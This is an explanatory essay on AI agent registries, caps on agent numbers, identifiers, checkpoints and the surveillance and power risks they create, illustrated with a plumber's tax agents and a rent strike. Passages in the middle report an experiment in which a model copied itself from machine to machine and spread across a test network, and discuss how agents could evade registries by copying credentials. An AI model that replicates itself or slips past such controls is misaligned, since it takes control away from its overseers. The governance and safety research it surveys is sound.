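# Surveillance and power-concentration risks of comprehensive AI agent registries

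## What an agent registry is and why some people want to cap agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on outside systems, such as websites, bank accounts and email, with little supervision. An agent registry is a record that links agents to identifiers and, directly or indirectly, to the people or organisations they act for. Most registry proposals aim at accountability, so that when an agent runs a scam or disrupts a website, someone can find out whose agent it was. A separate and smaller body of writing argues that society should limit how many AIs come into existence. Enforcing such a limit would require a nearly complete registry. Whoever kept that registry might be able to see much of what citizens do through their agents, and to stop them from doing it.

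### One tax return, four agents

Suppose a self-employed plumber asks an AI agent to file her tax return. The agent starts three copies of itself to help. One fetches her bank statements, another sorts a year of receipts, and the third checks which expenses she may deduct. Four copies are now running, and each is called an instance. The plumber is the principal of all four, meaning the person they act for, although she asked for only one and may never learn of the others. The company that runs the agents for her is the deployer.

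A registry needs a registrar to admit the four agents, remove them when they finish and answer queries about them. The registrar could be a state body or a private firm. The tax office's website is a checkpoint if it blocks unregistered agents. The plumber's delegated activity is whatever she does through her agents, which here involves her income, her bank account and possibly her health, if she claims for medical costs.

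Whether the registry shows one agent or four depends on how it defines an agent. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, would count four. They tie an instance to an initial user and a context window (the text a model has in front of it), which is roughly one chat session. On their definition, even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), which models how AI populations grow, counts active AI systems rather than machines, processes or API calls (single requests from one program to another). *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) measures population size by computing power, so one large deployed model counts as several instances. The choice hardly matters for tracing a scam, but it matters a lot once there is a cap (a limit on the total number of agents) and a quota (one holder's share of that total),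 because the plumber's tax return could use up one unit of her quota or four.

### Recording, permitting and capping

A registry can do three things. It can record agents so that someone can look them up later. It can make registration a condition of acting, so that an unregistered agent cannot move money or file a form. Or it can limit the number of agents, with the registrar refusing new entries once the total reaches a ceiling. A registry that only records agents can still be useful if some are missing, but a cap fails if many are, because agents that can act without registering escape the limit.

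Most of the well-known proposals would record agents, and some would add limited permit requirements. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose identifiers and records, and they consider refusing service to unidentified agents an option worth studying. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments. They think governments could require identifiers for large financial transactions, but universal requirements "might not be warranted". They also suggest that service providers could slow down agents without identifiers, but write that "instances without IDs should still be allowed to access services".

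Legal scholars have borrowed from company law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's tiered regime, in which basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may access and how autonomous it is. Deployers get legal protections in return, so the scheme relies more on reward than on refusal. *Law at the Speed of AI* itself proposes a registration that ties each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define its authority.

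*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues, however, that finding the human behind an agent will often not be enough. That person may live in another jurisdiction, have no money to pay damages, or be unable to control everything the agent does. The paper therefore also proposes what it calls the A-corp, as a way to tell one agent from another. A cap would require this too, since nobody can limit the number of agents without knowing what counts as one.

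*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes hard limits on how agentic a system may be, measured by how rigidly it holds its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. This would not limit the number of agents, so a billion could run as long as each stayed within the limits.

### The reason for a cap

The argument for capping agents is that many acts that wrong nobody could together harm people. An accountancy firm that starts one more bookkeeping agent steals from no one and breaks no contract. But if every firm does the same, human bookkeepers may no longer be able to earn a living, though no single firm will have caused this. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes a similar point about machines that might be conscious. Human interests could suffer even if "no deontological violations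 would occur" (roughly, nobody breaches a moral duty to anybody). Such minds could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and scarce resources. They could also multiply very fast, because software copies quickly and exactly wherever hardware is available. If people keep making copies until each one earns only what it costs to run, wages could fall towards that cost, which may be too little for a human to live on. Laws against theft and fraud don't prevent this. Market prices would restrain it only to the extent that whoever starts an agent bears the full cost, and much of the cost falls on other people. Some people therefore conclude that someone has to limit the total number of agents. Whether agents displace people on this scale is an empirical question, and the case for a cap depends on the answer.

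### Who has proposed population limits, and in what words

The same two philosophers, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give the most explicit statement of the case for limits in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023). They offer their theses "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse them with confidence. Once it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, they write, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". They also argue that with digital minds, a universal basic income would soon require regulations on reproduction, whereas with human populations the need would arise only in the very long run. Their other concern is the welfare of the new minds, since firms and states that create minds for profit may not care whether those minds have good lives.

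They say that enforcement would require society to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, "including by monitoring privately owned computers". To soften this, they suggest using a digital inspector with full access to a machine. Anyone could read the inspector's source code, and it could discard its memories after reporting whether a crime was under way.

Only some of this applies to the plumber's tax agents. They have no vote and draw no basic income, and Bostrom and Shulman are writing about minds that may matter morally in their own right. "Regulate" is also broader than "cap". A rule that every new mind must have a decent life would regulate creation without limiting the total number of minds.

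The argument about wages does carry over, and so does a worry about crowding. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) opposes indiscriminately excluding agents from the internet, but it grants that an internet full of agents could move at a pace that makes human use increasingly impossible in some places. It would allow restrictions that keep agents out of spaces whose core interests conflict with an influx of agents. Restricting where agents can go is much milder than capping how many there are.

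The arguments for capping ordinary task agents come largely from writing about digital minds, while the mechanisms for implementing a cap come from writing about agent identifiers. Neither of the two 2024 papers that developed those mechanisms proposes a limit on the number of agents.

### The three measures in "Visibility into AI Agents"

Those two papers share seven authors, including Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. *IDs for AI Systems* builds on the discussion of identifiers in the earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents*. The earlier paper defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and assesses three ways of getting it.

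An agent identifier shows that an agent is involved in an interaction. It could be a watermark in an image or a line in the request an agent sends to a website. Whoever designs the identifier has to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies the particular agent. A deployer could also attach what the paper calls an agent card. For the plumber's main agent, the card might list the goal she gave it, the outside tools it can use, the security tests the underlying model has passed, and her name. For a helper agent, the card might also show that another agent started it.

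Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, probably with software, and flagging or blocking some of them. The deployer doesn't need to store anything to do this, just as a messaging service can filter abusive messages without keeping everyone's chats. According to the paper, monitoring could, among other things, enforce "usage caps for particular users or agents" and flag the use of a large number of sub-agents. These measures are the closest the paper comes to a numerical limit, and they apply to individual users and agents rather than to the total number of agents.

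Activity logs are records of an agent's inputs and outputs. They can hold brief summaries or, in high-risk settings, everything the agent did. Investigators would use them after an incident, and researchers could use them to study effects that take years to show. For that research, the deployer might have to keep logs well after an agent has stopped running, and combine the logs of different agents when one continues another's work.

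All three measures are easiest to apply when a deployer runs the agents, because the deployer can already see everything that goes in and out. A user who runs an agent on her own hardware avoids them. For such cases, the paper suggests that cloud providers could ask large customers to prove that they have visibility measures in place, and that banks or websites could refuse agents without trusted identifiers.

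*IDs for AI Systems* then describes the identifier in more detail. An ID is a container for a unique string that refers to one instance, plus attributes, which can be any information about that instance. One suggested attribute is a link to the instances that created it and to those it has created. For example, a scammer's agent might start sub-agents with several different deployers and have each of them make fraudulent phone calls. If the telephone company records each calling agent's ID, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and from there to the scammer. Chan and colleagues say that, on a conservative view, the IDs would save investigators time in this case but wouldn't make possible anything that was impossible before. The same links could also be used to trace the helper that sorted the receipts back to the plumber.

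### What the researchers said about privacy and power

Chan and colleagues acknowledge these risks in the visibility paper. If agents take over a wide range of human activities, they write, information about the agents might be "tantamount to information about the users of those agents". Watching agents may even be easier than watching people, because so much of the activity passes through a few deployers. Governments or deployers may abuse that position to carry out unjustified surveillance. Involving cloud companies increases the risk, because a handful of them dominate the market and monitoring their users would amount to monitoring much of society.

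They worry that the checkpoints could concentrate power. If useful services accept only agents from certified deployers, users will feel strong pressure to use those deployers, whose logging may be invasive and whose agents may suit them badly. The paper's example is a user who needs an agent that works in a language with little training data. In a shorter post, also called *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan warns that users could be locked into agents that do not serve their interests.

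*IDs for AI Systems* describes other ways this could happen. A bare identifier reveals nothing about the user, but the deployer may keep a database that matches identifiers to accounts. Attackers could steal that database, and an overreaching government could force the deployer to give it access. Websites could recognise a returning identifier and build a profile, as they do with cookies. An ID scheme could also become compulsory in practice without any law requiring it. If agents come to deal mainly with other agents that carry IDs, people whose agents have none may be so disadvantaged that they have "no choice but to submit".

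These warnings were written before anyone had run such a scheme at scale, so they should be treated only as careful arguments about what might happen. To reduce the risks, Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards, identifiers only for high-risk tools, more attention to business use than to personal use, and limiting data access to what a legitimate purpose needs. In the ID paper, they would limit any requirements to settings such as large payments and contact with strangers. Most of these remedies protect people by leaving much agent activity out of the scheme.

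A cap on the number of agents is hard to apply without high coverage, which is the share of all running agents that are in the registry. A registrar who sees only the agents that make large payments does not know how many agents there are. A cap would therefore create pressure to loosen, first of all, the limits on scope that make the 2024 proposals fairly mild.

The question is whether a registry complete enough to enforce a cap also lets the registrar watch and control what people delegate to their agents. A registrar can have one of these powers without the other. One who knows only that an unnamed holder is running four agents can still remove them, and the plumber will miss her filing deadline even though nobody has read her return. With full logs but no power to remove agents, a registrar could read the whole return but could not stop it from being filed.

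## What a registry must know before it can enforce a cap

To enforce a cap, a registrar has to know how many agents are running and keep that number under the limit. Nearly all the entries have to be right at the same time, whereas police tracing a scam need only the entry for one agent. The registrar therefore needs four things, each of which creates records about people: a rule for what counts as one agent, a way to stop people from enrolling twice, notice when an agent stops running, and a way to find or shut out unregistered agents.

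### What counts as one agent

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends a batch of small, cheap models to probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI knocks on the door, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or eighteen, and it is unclear whether the other companies' models belong to the same agent.

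Agents are also hard to follow over time. An agent can receive new weights (the numbers that make up the model), new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original is left. It can also split into copies that each keep a different part of its memory, or merge with other agents. Behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent, because two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

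The paper proposes that the law punish and reward agents directly. Punishing one agent won't deter another that doesn't share its goals, so that proposal requires the boundaries between agents to be drawn according to their goals. A cap only requires the registrar to count agents, so the rule for what counts as one agent can be arbitrary. But people will arrange their agents to suit whatever rule the registrar picks. Under four possible rules, the agents in the plumber's tax return, where one agent started three helpers, would be counted as follows.

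| What the registrar counts | Units the tax return uses | What the registrar has to learn | How to get more work out of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instances | 4 | When each copy starts and stops | Give each instance more to do |
| Requests from a principal | 1 | Which instances serve the same request | Bundle many jobs into one request |
| Companies that own agents | 1 | Who owns each company | Put every agent under one company |
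| Computing power | Whatever the four copies use | How much computing each holder uses | Use a more efficient model |

A cap on the number of instances is the most direct rule, but it needs the most detailed records. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a system that could count instances, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). When a registered agent copies itself or starts a helper, the new agent gets its own entry under its creator's. The rules attached to an agent can limit how often it copies itself, on which machines and for how many generations, and they can set ceilings for the whole group. That would be enough to enforce a quota, but it would also leave a record of which agent created which on every job. Anyone who could read the plumber's records would see how her agent had divided up the work.

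Agents may also start and stop quickly. The average number running at once equals the number that start each second multiplied by their average lifetime in seconds. Suppose a cap allows 5 million agents at a time, the cap is full, and the average agent lasts one minute. About 83,000 agents then start every second, or 7.2 billion a day, and the registrar has to record every start and stop. If the average agent lasts a tenth of a second, 50 million start every second. *How to Count AIs* estimates that one check against a registry will take 100 to 300 milliseconds. Many of these agents would therefore finish before the registry answered.

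A registrar could exempt very short-lived agents, but people could then get a long job done with a chain of them, each leaving notes for the next. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports an experiment by a security team at the AI company Anthropic in which a model copied itself from machine to machine, and each generation left notes for its successor. The copies' success rate at getting the model running on new hardware rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Although the experiment tested self-copying, it suggests that an agent's short life need not limit what a series of agents can do.

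### Why the A-corp does not suit a cap

*How to Count AIs* proposes solving the counting problem with the A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. The AI in charge holds a secret digital key, and an action legally counts as the company's only if someone used the key or a pass issued with it. One pass might let a helper inspect network settings, while another lets a helper spend up to $100. A bank that receives a payment order checks the pass and doesn't need to know whether yesterday's order came from the same AI. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the pass to the key and then to the owner.

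The company pays for whatever its AIs do with these passes, so the AI in charge has a reason to give wide powers only to AIs that share its goals. If it chooses badly, the company loses its money and can no longer buy the computing power its AIs run on. The paper predicts that the surviving A-corps will behave like single agents with consistent goals. The markets in question don't exist yet, though the prediction follows a familiar argument about ordinary firms.

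Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't help with a cap, because the A-corp is designed to work without anyone knowing how many AIs it contains. An accountancy firm's A-corp could go from four bookkeeping agents to forty thousand, and the registry would show no change. Capping A-corps to limit agents would be like capping firms to limit employees. It would also push people to put more agents under fewer A-corps.

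If the registrar instead allowed each A-corp a hundred instances, it would again have to count instances, and owners would have a reason to form more A-corps. The paper argues that registration fees, capital requirements and internal inconvenience would discourage AIs from creating a new A-corp for every instance. Those costs might be enough when splitting a company brings no benefit, but they are less likely to be enough when each new company is allowed another hundred instances.

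None of this counts against the A-corp as a way to assign liability, which is its purpose. A registrar could still use parts of it, because A-corps must disclose their owners and would own the computing power their agents use. The paper also mentions that voters could tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness. If size means money or computing power, enforcing that limit would not require counting agents.

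### Making sure each holder enrols once

A registrar can cap the total number of agents without knowing who holds each one. It could give out 5 million places to whoever asks first or pays most. But a few large companies might then take nearly all of them, so a cap would probably come with quotas for each holder. Quotas fail if people can enrol more than once. If each person may run ten agents, someone with five accounts can run fifty.

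AULA could prevent this by linking each entry to a national digital identity, such as Singapore's Singpass or India's Aadhaar. This would be harder in the United States, which has no federal digital identity statute. A registrar there would have to combine state driving licences with the government's Login.gov accounts.

A registry that enforces a cap would hold a list of everyone who uses agents and how many each person has. In AULA, the public can look up an agent but not a person, and the public entry doesn't contain the owner's name. The registrar still holds the name and discloses it when the country's law provides for it. Cryptographic methods might let people prove, without giving their names, that they have enrolled only once.

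Companies make a cap harder to enforce because one person can own many of them. *How to Count AIs* points out that many American states don't require limited liability companies to disclose their owners. A registrar who set agent quotas for companies would therefore have to find out who owned each one and keep a second register of owners, updated whenever a company was sold.

### Knowing when an agent has stopped

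If finished agents stay on the register, the cap blocks new agents while there is still room. Each agent could send a message when it stops, but agents crash and people switch off their laptops, so entries would also need to expire unless the agent renews them. AULA records when an agent's owner retires it, and an agent's authority can lapse if the agent goes too long without contacting the system that stores its records.

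The renewal period affects both accuracy and privacy. Suppose every agent runs for ten minutes and every entry lasts an hour. The register would show six times as many agents as were really running, so a cap of 5 million would allow only about 830,000. Renewing every minute would fix most of this, but the registrar would know to the minute when each person's agents were running, which for someone who mostly uses agents at work would be close to a record of their working hours.

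### How many agents are missing

If *R* registered agents are running and the registry covers a fraction *c* of all running agents, the true total is *R*/*c*. For example, suppose the cap is 5 million and registered agents fill it. At 80% coverage, 6.25 million agents are running, 1.25 million of them outside the cap.

The registrar can look up *R* but has to estimate *c*. If coverage is between 60% and 90%, the true total is between 5.6 million and 8.3 million. The registrar could narrow this range by sampling the agents that visit certain websites and checking what share are registered. But the sample would leave out agents that never visit those websites, and these are probably the least likely to be registered.

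Lowering the cap to make up for the missing agents may not work either. At 80% coverage, the registrar could aim for a true total of 5 million by cutting the number of registered agents from 5 million to 4 million. Suppose the owners of half of the million removed agents obey the rule and shut them down, while the other owners keep theirs running without registering. With the 1.25 million agents that were already unregistered, there would now be 1.75 million unregistered agents. The true total would be 5.75 million, and coverage would have fallen to about 70%.

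People can fail to register an agent without trying to evade a cap. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that many organisations have agents that employees brought in through general-purpose tools without the board or executives knowing. It also warns that a registry's coverage falls for as long as people deploy agents without registering them, and argues for requiring registration from the start.

### Refusing unregistered agents at checkpoints

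AULA relies on what the paper calls the admission rule to raise coverage. An organisation that adopts the rule turns away any agent that cannot present a valid registration. It can do this on its own, and it could also build the rule into the software that runs its own agents. For example, NVIDIA's OpenShell passes every connection an agent opens through a supervisor, which could refuse to connect to unregistered agents elsewhere. Each organisation that adopts the rule gives others a reason to register their agents, because unregistered agents could still run but would have fewer and fewer places to do business.

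This is plausible, but *Law at the Speed of AI* lists empirical validation among its open questions. Two companies, Nooriam and LexChip, have filed provisional patent applications on the architecture and would gain if governments adopted it.

*How to Count AIs* argues that voluntary refusal would probably not be enough. Some services would rather not check whom they are dealing with, because checking costs money and may drive customers away. Some customers and sellers both want to stay anonymous. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check the AI beforehand. The paper therefore proposes that the law require agents to register and businesses to check them, with penalties that might include shared liability for businesses that don't.

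Under this plan, humans acting for themselves would avoid new identity checks only if a checkpoint can tell a human from an agent. Suppose an unregistered agent logs in to the tax office with the plumber's password and clicks through the forms in her browser. To the tax office, this looks like the plumber. To keep such agents out, the tax office may have to ask everyone to prove that they are human, including people who have never used an agent.

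Checkpoints also miss work that never passes through them. An accountancy firm could replace its bookkeepers with a thousand unregistered agents that sort receipts and draft accounts on its own machines, then have an employee or one registered agent file the results. AULA partly addresses this, since a registered agent would refuse to pass on messages for unregistered copies of itself, but that doesn't help when a person transfers the files.

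### What the checks leave behind

Each check can leave an entry in a log. If 5 million agents each went through 40 checks a day, they would produce 200 million entries a day, or 73 billion a year. If the plumber kept four agents running, 160 of those daily entries would be about her, or more than 58,000 a year. Systems that handle this volume already exist. *How to Count AIs* notes that Let's Encrypt, an organisation that issues security certificates to websites, answers more than 4 billion requests a day.

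How much an entry reveals depends on the design. *Law at the Speed of AI* gives a sample message from an agent that wants to spend 12,000 Australian dollars. The message shows that the agent may negotiate and buy, its spending limit is 50,000 dollars, its purpose is data licensing, and its authority lasts until the end of the year. The seller would have learned much of this from the purchase anyway.

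In AULA, the seller can check the agent's credential (the signed proof of its registration and powers) without contacting the registry at that moment, so the registrar doesn't have to learn about the deal. The registry holds identities and legal changes such as a transfer of ownership. A separate system records each check, normally without the content of the deal.

A cap makes this separation hard to keep because software can copy a credential. Suppose the plumber's agent makes a hundred copies of itself, and each shows the same credential to a different website. To each website, and to the registrar, the copies look like one registered agent. To detect that the same credential was used at a bank and a shop in the same second, the bank and the shop would have to send their logs to one place or check with the registrar each time an agent arrives. Tracing a scam requires neither, because each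 business can keep its own log until the police ask for it. Hardware that prevents a credential from being extracted could stop some of this copying, and cryptographic methods could detect some of it without identifying anyone.

*How to Count AIs* compares its registry to card payments. A shop learns that a card is valid, while the bank that issued it knows whose card it is and reveals this only when the law compels it to. This would keep the customer's identity from the shop. But a registrar who answered every check as it happened would have a record of every check, just as the bank has a record of every payment.

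### Searching private computers

The registrar could instead search for unregistered agents on the machines where they run. Bostrom and Shulman suggested something similar for digital minds when they discussed monitoring privately owned computers. Such a search could find the accountancy firm's hidden agents, which a checkpoint would miss. But it would mean examining the computers of people who have done nothing wrong, and even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many of them.

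Suppose 10,000 people in a population of 1 million run unregistered agents, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It flags 9,500 offenders and 19,800 innocent people. About two out of three people flagged are innocent, because innocent people outnumber offenders 99 to 1.

The share of flagged people who are innocent rises as more people comply with the cap. If only 0.1% of people run unregistered agents, the same detector flags 950 offenders and 19,980 innocent people, so more than 95% of those flagged are innocent. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would do much better. If 1% of people were offenders, it would flag 9,500 offenders and only 990 innocent people. Running a poor detector twice may not help, because a harmless program that triggered it once is likely to trigger it again. Someone would then have to search the files on the flagged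 computers, and in the first example most of the people searched would be innocent.

A correct detection can also implicate the wrong person. In the same experiment by Anthropic's team, the self-copying model spread to all eight machines of a test network in four out of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. But the team expects models small enough to run on internet-connected household devices to have this ability by the end of 2026. An inspector might then find an unregistered agent on a device whose owner didn't know it was there.

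Checkpoints would record a great deal about people who comply, and searches would mostly disturb people who have nothing to hide. A registrar trying to protect office jobs might need both, since office work is easy to do on a private machine.

### Whether the registrar must know what the agent knows

The LessWrong post *Severe control over AI agents as a tool for mass-surveillance* criticises *IDs for AI Systems*. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions and the information it has. According to the post, an agent would get an ID only if someone had judged all three safe, so whoever issues the IDs "must know everything about it". For a personal agent, this could include its owner's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. The post's author worries most about the 93% of humanity who, by the figures he uses, live outside liberal democracies and could not rely on oversight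 to limit the damage.

The argument depends on the ID also being a safety certificate. Chan and colleagues define an ID as a unique string to which people may attach other information, so it need not certify anything. If a government did want to certify agents, the developer could have the plumber's model tested once for all its users, without anyone seeing her receipts. That test would not cover her instructions, and a model that passes every test can still be told to invent expenses. To certify her particular agent, an examiner would need to see the instructions and probably the documents, and to look again whenever she changed them. The post is right about this kind of certification, even if "everything" is an exaggeration.

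A registry needs little information to count agents. An entry could record that holder 4471 started an agent at 9:02 and that it stopped at 9:12. With a rule for what counts as an agent and a way to check that each holder enrolled only once, this is enough to apply a quota, and it reveals nothing about the holder's income or health. Both registry proposals would store more because they serve other purposes. The registry in *How to Count AIs*, for example, could list which markets an agent may trade in and how much it may commit, so that businesses can check its authority.

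The post proposes requiring full IDs only for business and government agents. Personal agents would carry at most a user ID and perhaps the model version, and anything more would require a court order. This protects privacy better than a full register but would not support a cap on all agents, because a thousand copies could show the same user ID. A cap on business agents alone might be enough if the aim is to stop firms from replacing their staff. But firms would then have a reason to pass off their agents as their employees' personal ones, and someone would have to decide whether the self-employed plumber's tax agent counts as business or personal.

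A registrar who never sees what an agent knows may still guess much of it from the checkpoint logs. If holder 4471's agents go through checks at the tax office, a bank and a cancer clinic in one week, the registrar can suspect that the holder is ill without reading any messages. The holder's number gives little protection if the registrar also keeps the list that matches numbers to names.

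## How control of a registry becomes power over people

A registrar who guesses from checkpoint logs that someone is ill gains power over that person when the registrar also controls whether their agents can work. The guess alone does not make the person do anything. A registrar who enforces a cap on agents can see who delegates what, refuse new agents, revoke registered ones, and decide how many each holder may run.

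### Seeing, refusing, revoking and allocating

A registrar needs a link from each agent to its holder and a record of where the agent goes to see who delegates what. AULA, the registry design in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would link every registered agent to its holder because it rejects entries with ambiguous ownership. AULA keeps the records of checks in a separate system, so the registrar could know that a tenant has three agents without knowing that one of them visited a housing lawyer.

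A registrar who also inspects agents for safety sees far more than one who only registers them. In a 2025 newsletter, Leathern describes a "verification paradox" in which the more an agent can do, the more closely somebody has to monitor it, and monitoring the agent also means monitoring its owner. An auditor would need access to the agent's memory, which includes what it has learned about the owner's preferences and relationships.

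A registrar who refuses to register an agent shuts it out of every service that asks for registration. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, online platforms already have almost unlimited discretion to block users' agents or degrade their access, and they often do so in secret. But each platform's refusal closes only one website to the agent. Delaying registration can have the same effect as refusing it, for example when an application stays "under review" until after a court date.

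To revoke an agent, the registrar marks its entry invalid, and checkpoints stop accepting it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists two registry systems, the Agent Name Service and the NANDA Index, that support revocation at scale. The same command can remove a thousand agents whether they belong to a scammer or a charity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, wants agents to stop acting as if they were the user. If agents had their own identities, a registrar could cut off an agent and leave its owner's accounts open. People would then not lose access to all their accounts over one faulty agent, but officials may suspend agents more readily because the step seems mild.

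Allocating places in a registry gives the registrar power only if the number of agents is capped. Without a cap, a landlord can start another agent without taking a place from his tenants. Once a cap is reached, someone has to give up a place before the landlord can add an agent, and the registrar decides who. The registrar could also reserve extra places for "essential services" and decide which services qualify, favouring some holders without accusing the others of anything.

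### A rent strike

Suppose 300 households rent from a company that has not repaired their broken heating, and 240 of them agree to pay their rent into a separate account until it does. Each household has an agent that records faults and answers letters. The tenants' association runs six more agents, which compare complaints, keep track of the money and draft court filings. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes much the same use as a benefit of agents, which could help people identify common grievances and coordinate a complaint.

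The company reports the association to the registrar. The registrar uses its power to see by looking up which agents have shown their registration to the association's six agents. This gives it a list of all 240 households, including some that had told nobody they were taking part. It then uses its power to revoke by suspending all 246 agents for a 21-day review.

The association applies to register six replacements, but the registrar refuses because holders under review may not add agents. Many households still have other agents for work or school, and they switch these to the strike. The registrar then uses its power over allocation to cut the quota for households in the district from five agents to one. It says places are scarce, but leaves the company's 400 places alone.

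Meanwhile, the company's agents send out 240 eviction notices, each with 14 days to reply. If each reply takes three hours by hand, the tenants have 720 hours of work. The review clears the association on day 21, a week after the deadline. Nobody has read a private message, arrested anyone or ruled that the strike was unlawful.

Suspending the association's agents at once would have been sensible if they had been forging repair reports or sending threats, and on the first day the registrar may not know whether they were. Much of the harm in this example arises because the suspension takes seconds but the review takes three weeks. A rule that paused the eviction deadline during the review would have prevented most of it.

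### What happens as people rely on agents more

The same suspension would do little to people who rarely use agents. Suppose a tenant has ten spare hours a week. If her agents do five hours of errands a week, she can do those herself and lose only some leisure. If they do 30 hours' worth, she can do only ten of those hours herself, and the other 20 hours of errands go undone every week.

New America's *AI Agents and Memory* describes an agent that helps its owner renew her driving licence by booking a test, applying for a disability placard and requesting a fee waiver, using her medical records and bank statements. If the agent submits an outdated medical record, she could lose benefits and access to public services without an explanation. That failure would be accidental, but a registrar could cause a similar one by suspending the agent partway through. New America also points out that agents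 carry information from one service to another. Someone who has relied on an agent to do this may no longer know which forms are outstanding or where her documents are.

Reliance also produces more records, and until recently people had some protection because there were too many to read. A clerk who reads one log entry every five seconds reads 5,760 in an eight-hour day, so a registry that logged 200 million checks a day would need about 35,000 clerks to read them all. If an AI system can read an entry for a hundredth of a cent, reading the whole day's log costs $20,000. The system can also look for patterns that clerks reading separate piles would miss, such as 240 households whose agents contact the same association in one week.

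Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour could let leaders expand surveillance and enforce laws selectively against political opponents.

There is evidence that a registrar would not see everything. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which examines the European Union's AI Act, finds that limited institutional capacity undermines the monitoring of agents. AI can analyze records when there are too few people to read them, but it cannot recover records that nobody kept, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* reports that agents connected to databases often lack complete audit trails. Gaps in the logs don't necessarily protect people, however, because a registrar who fills them with guesses may put tenants who never joined the strike on the list.

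### When the state is the registrar

A state can make registration compulsory, punish people who evade it, and combine the register with police, tax and benefits files. The tenants could not move to another registrar, and if the strike were unlawful, the state could use the list of 240 households to find people to prosecute. Governments have used older registers against the people listed in them, so this concern doesn't depend on anything new about AI.

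The same records that make agents safer can also be used to control people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, two organisations that work on AI safety in China, in which identification helps keep agents "transparent, traceable, and controllable throughout their lifecycle". The framework is about managing risks from AI, but a government that wanted to control people through their agents would need the same traceability.

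The state would also have to decide whether its own agents count toward the cap. It would probably exempt military and intelligence agents, since listing them could reveal operations. If it also exempted tax and benefits agents, the cap, which was meant to protect people from being crowded out, would weaken them against the government. A benefits office could use as many agents as it liked to review claims and withdraw payments, while each claimant could appeal only with the agents her quota allowed.

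Citizens can, however, vote a government out and often take it to court. AULA proposes that an independent operator run the registry, with duties to a court or regulator. This would protect people where judges can overrule ministers, but only weakly where ministers choose the judges and can dismiss them.

### When a company is the registrar

The power of a company that runs a registry depends on how many checkpoints accept only its registrations. If most do, the company can charge high fees, keep out rivals and make leaving expensive. It can't imprison anyone, though, and where several registries compete, an unhappy customer can leave.

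Older technologies show how this can happen without an outright ban. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare ad blockers, recommender systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters, which people hoped would act on users' behalf. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began letting through ads that met its criteria, and charged larger advertisers for inclusion. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of its Chrome browser that limited how many filtering rules an extension could have active at once. Google banned no ad blockers, but the change restricted what they could do, and Google sells more of the advertising they target than anyone else. It gave security and performance as its reasons, and developers still disagree about how much blocking the change prevented. A registrar who also sold agents could do something similar. If every new agent had to pass a $50,000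 test, small developers would disappear from the registry even if the registrar rejected none of them.

A private registry might work well for most people but leave some without recourse. Volunteers once did much of the work of filtering spam through shared blocklists, which had fairly open criteria and removal procedures. Large email providers later moved to their own classifiers, and they don't tell senders why a message failed to arrive. Inboxes improved, but according to Gamba and colleagues, the organised capacity to challenge the filtering rules collapsed. They don't claim that one change required the other. The equivalent for the tenants' association would be a registry that removes most scam agents but also removes the association's agent without ever explaining why.

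Industry bodies are already making some of the rules for agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, in 2024 and later gave it to a foundation. Most major providers have adopted the standard, and anyone can propose changes to it. But Gamba and colleagues report that a board of paying members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, decides the foundation's budget and membership criteria, and that user organisations have no formal standing. The protocol isn't a registry, but if a similar body ran one, the firms that sell agents would decide who could register.

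Leaving a registrar gets harder as people build their affairs around it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models this problem for platforms that can block users' agents, and a simplified version applies to registrars. Suppose a shopkeeper could spend $6,000 adapting her business to registered agents and gain $10,000 from it. Once she has spent the money, the registrar can demand half the gain as the price of staying registered, leaving her with $5,000, less than she spent. If she expects this, she won't invest, and the project's net gain of $4,000 is lost.

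Zhang and Xu propose that platforms should have to admit agents that meet a verifiable standard, for example on security, data use and request rates, and should remain free to refuse the rest. The proposal recognizes that platforms have good reasons to refuse agents, which can overload a service or expose other people's data. Their simulations illustrate the model but do not estimate its effects in any real dispute. Someone would also have to decide which agents meet the standard, and that body would gain much of the discretion the platforms lost.

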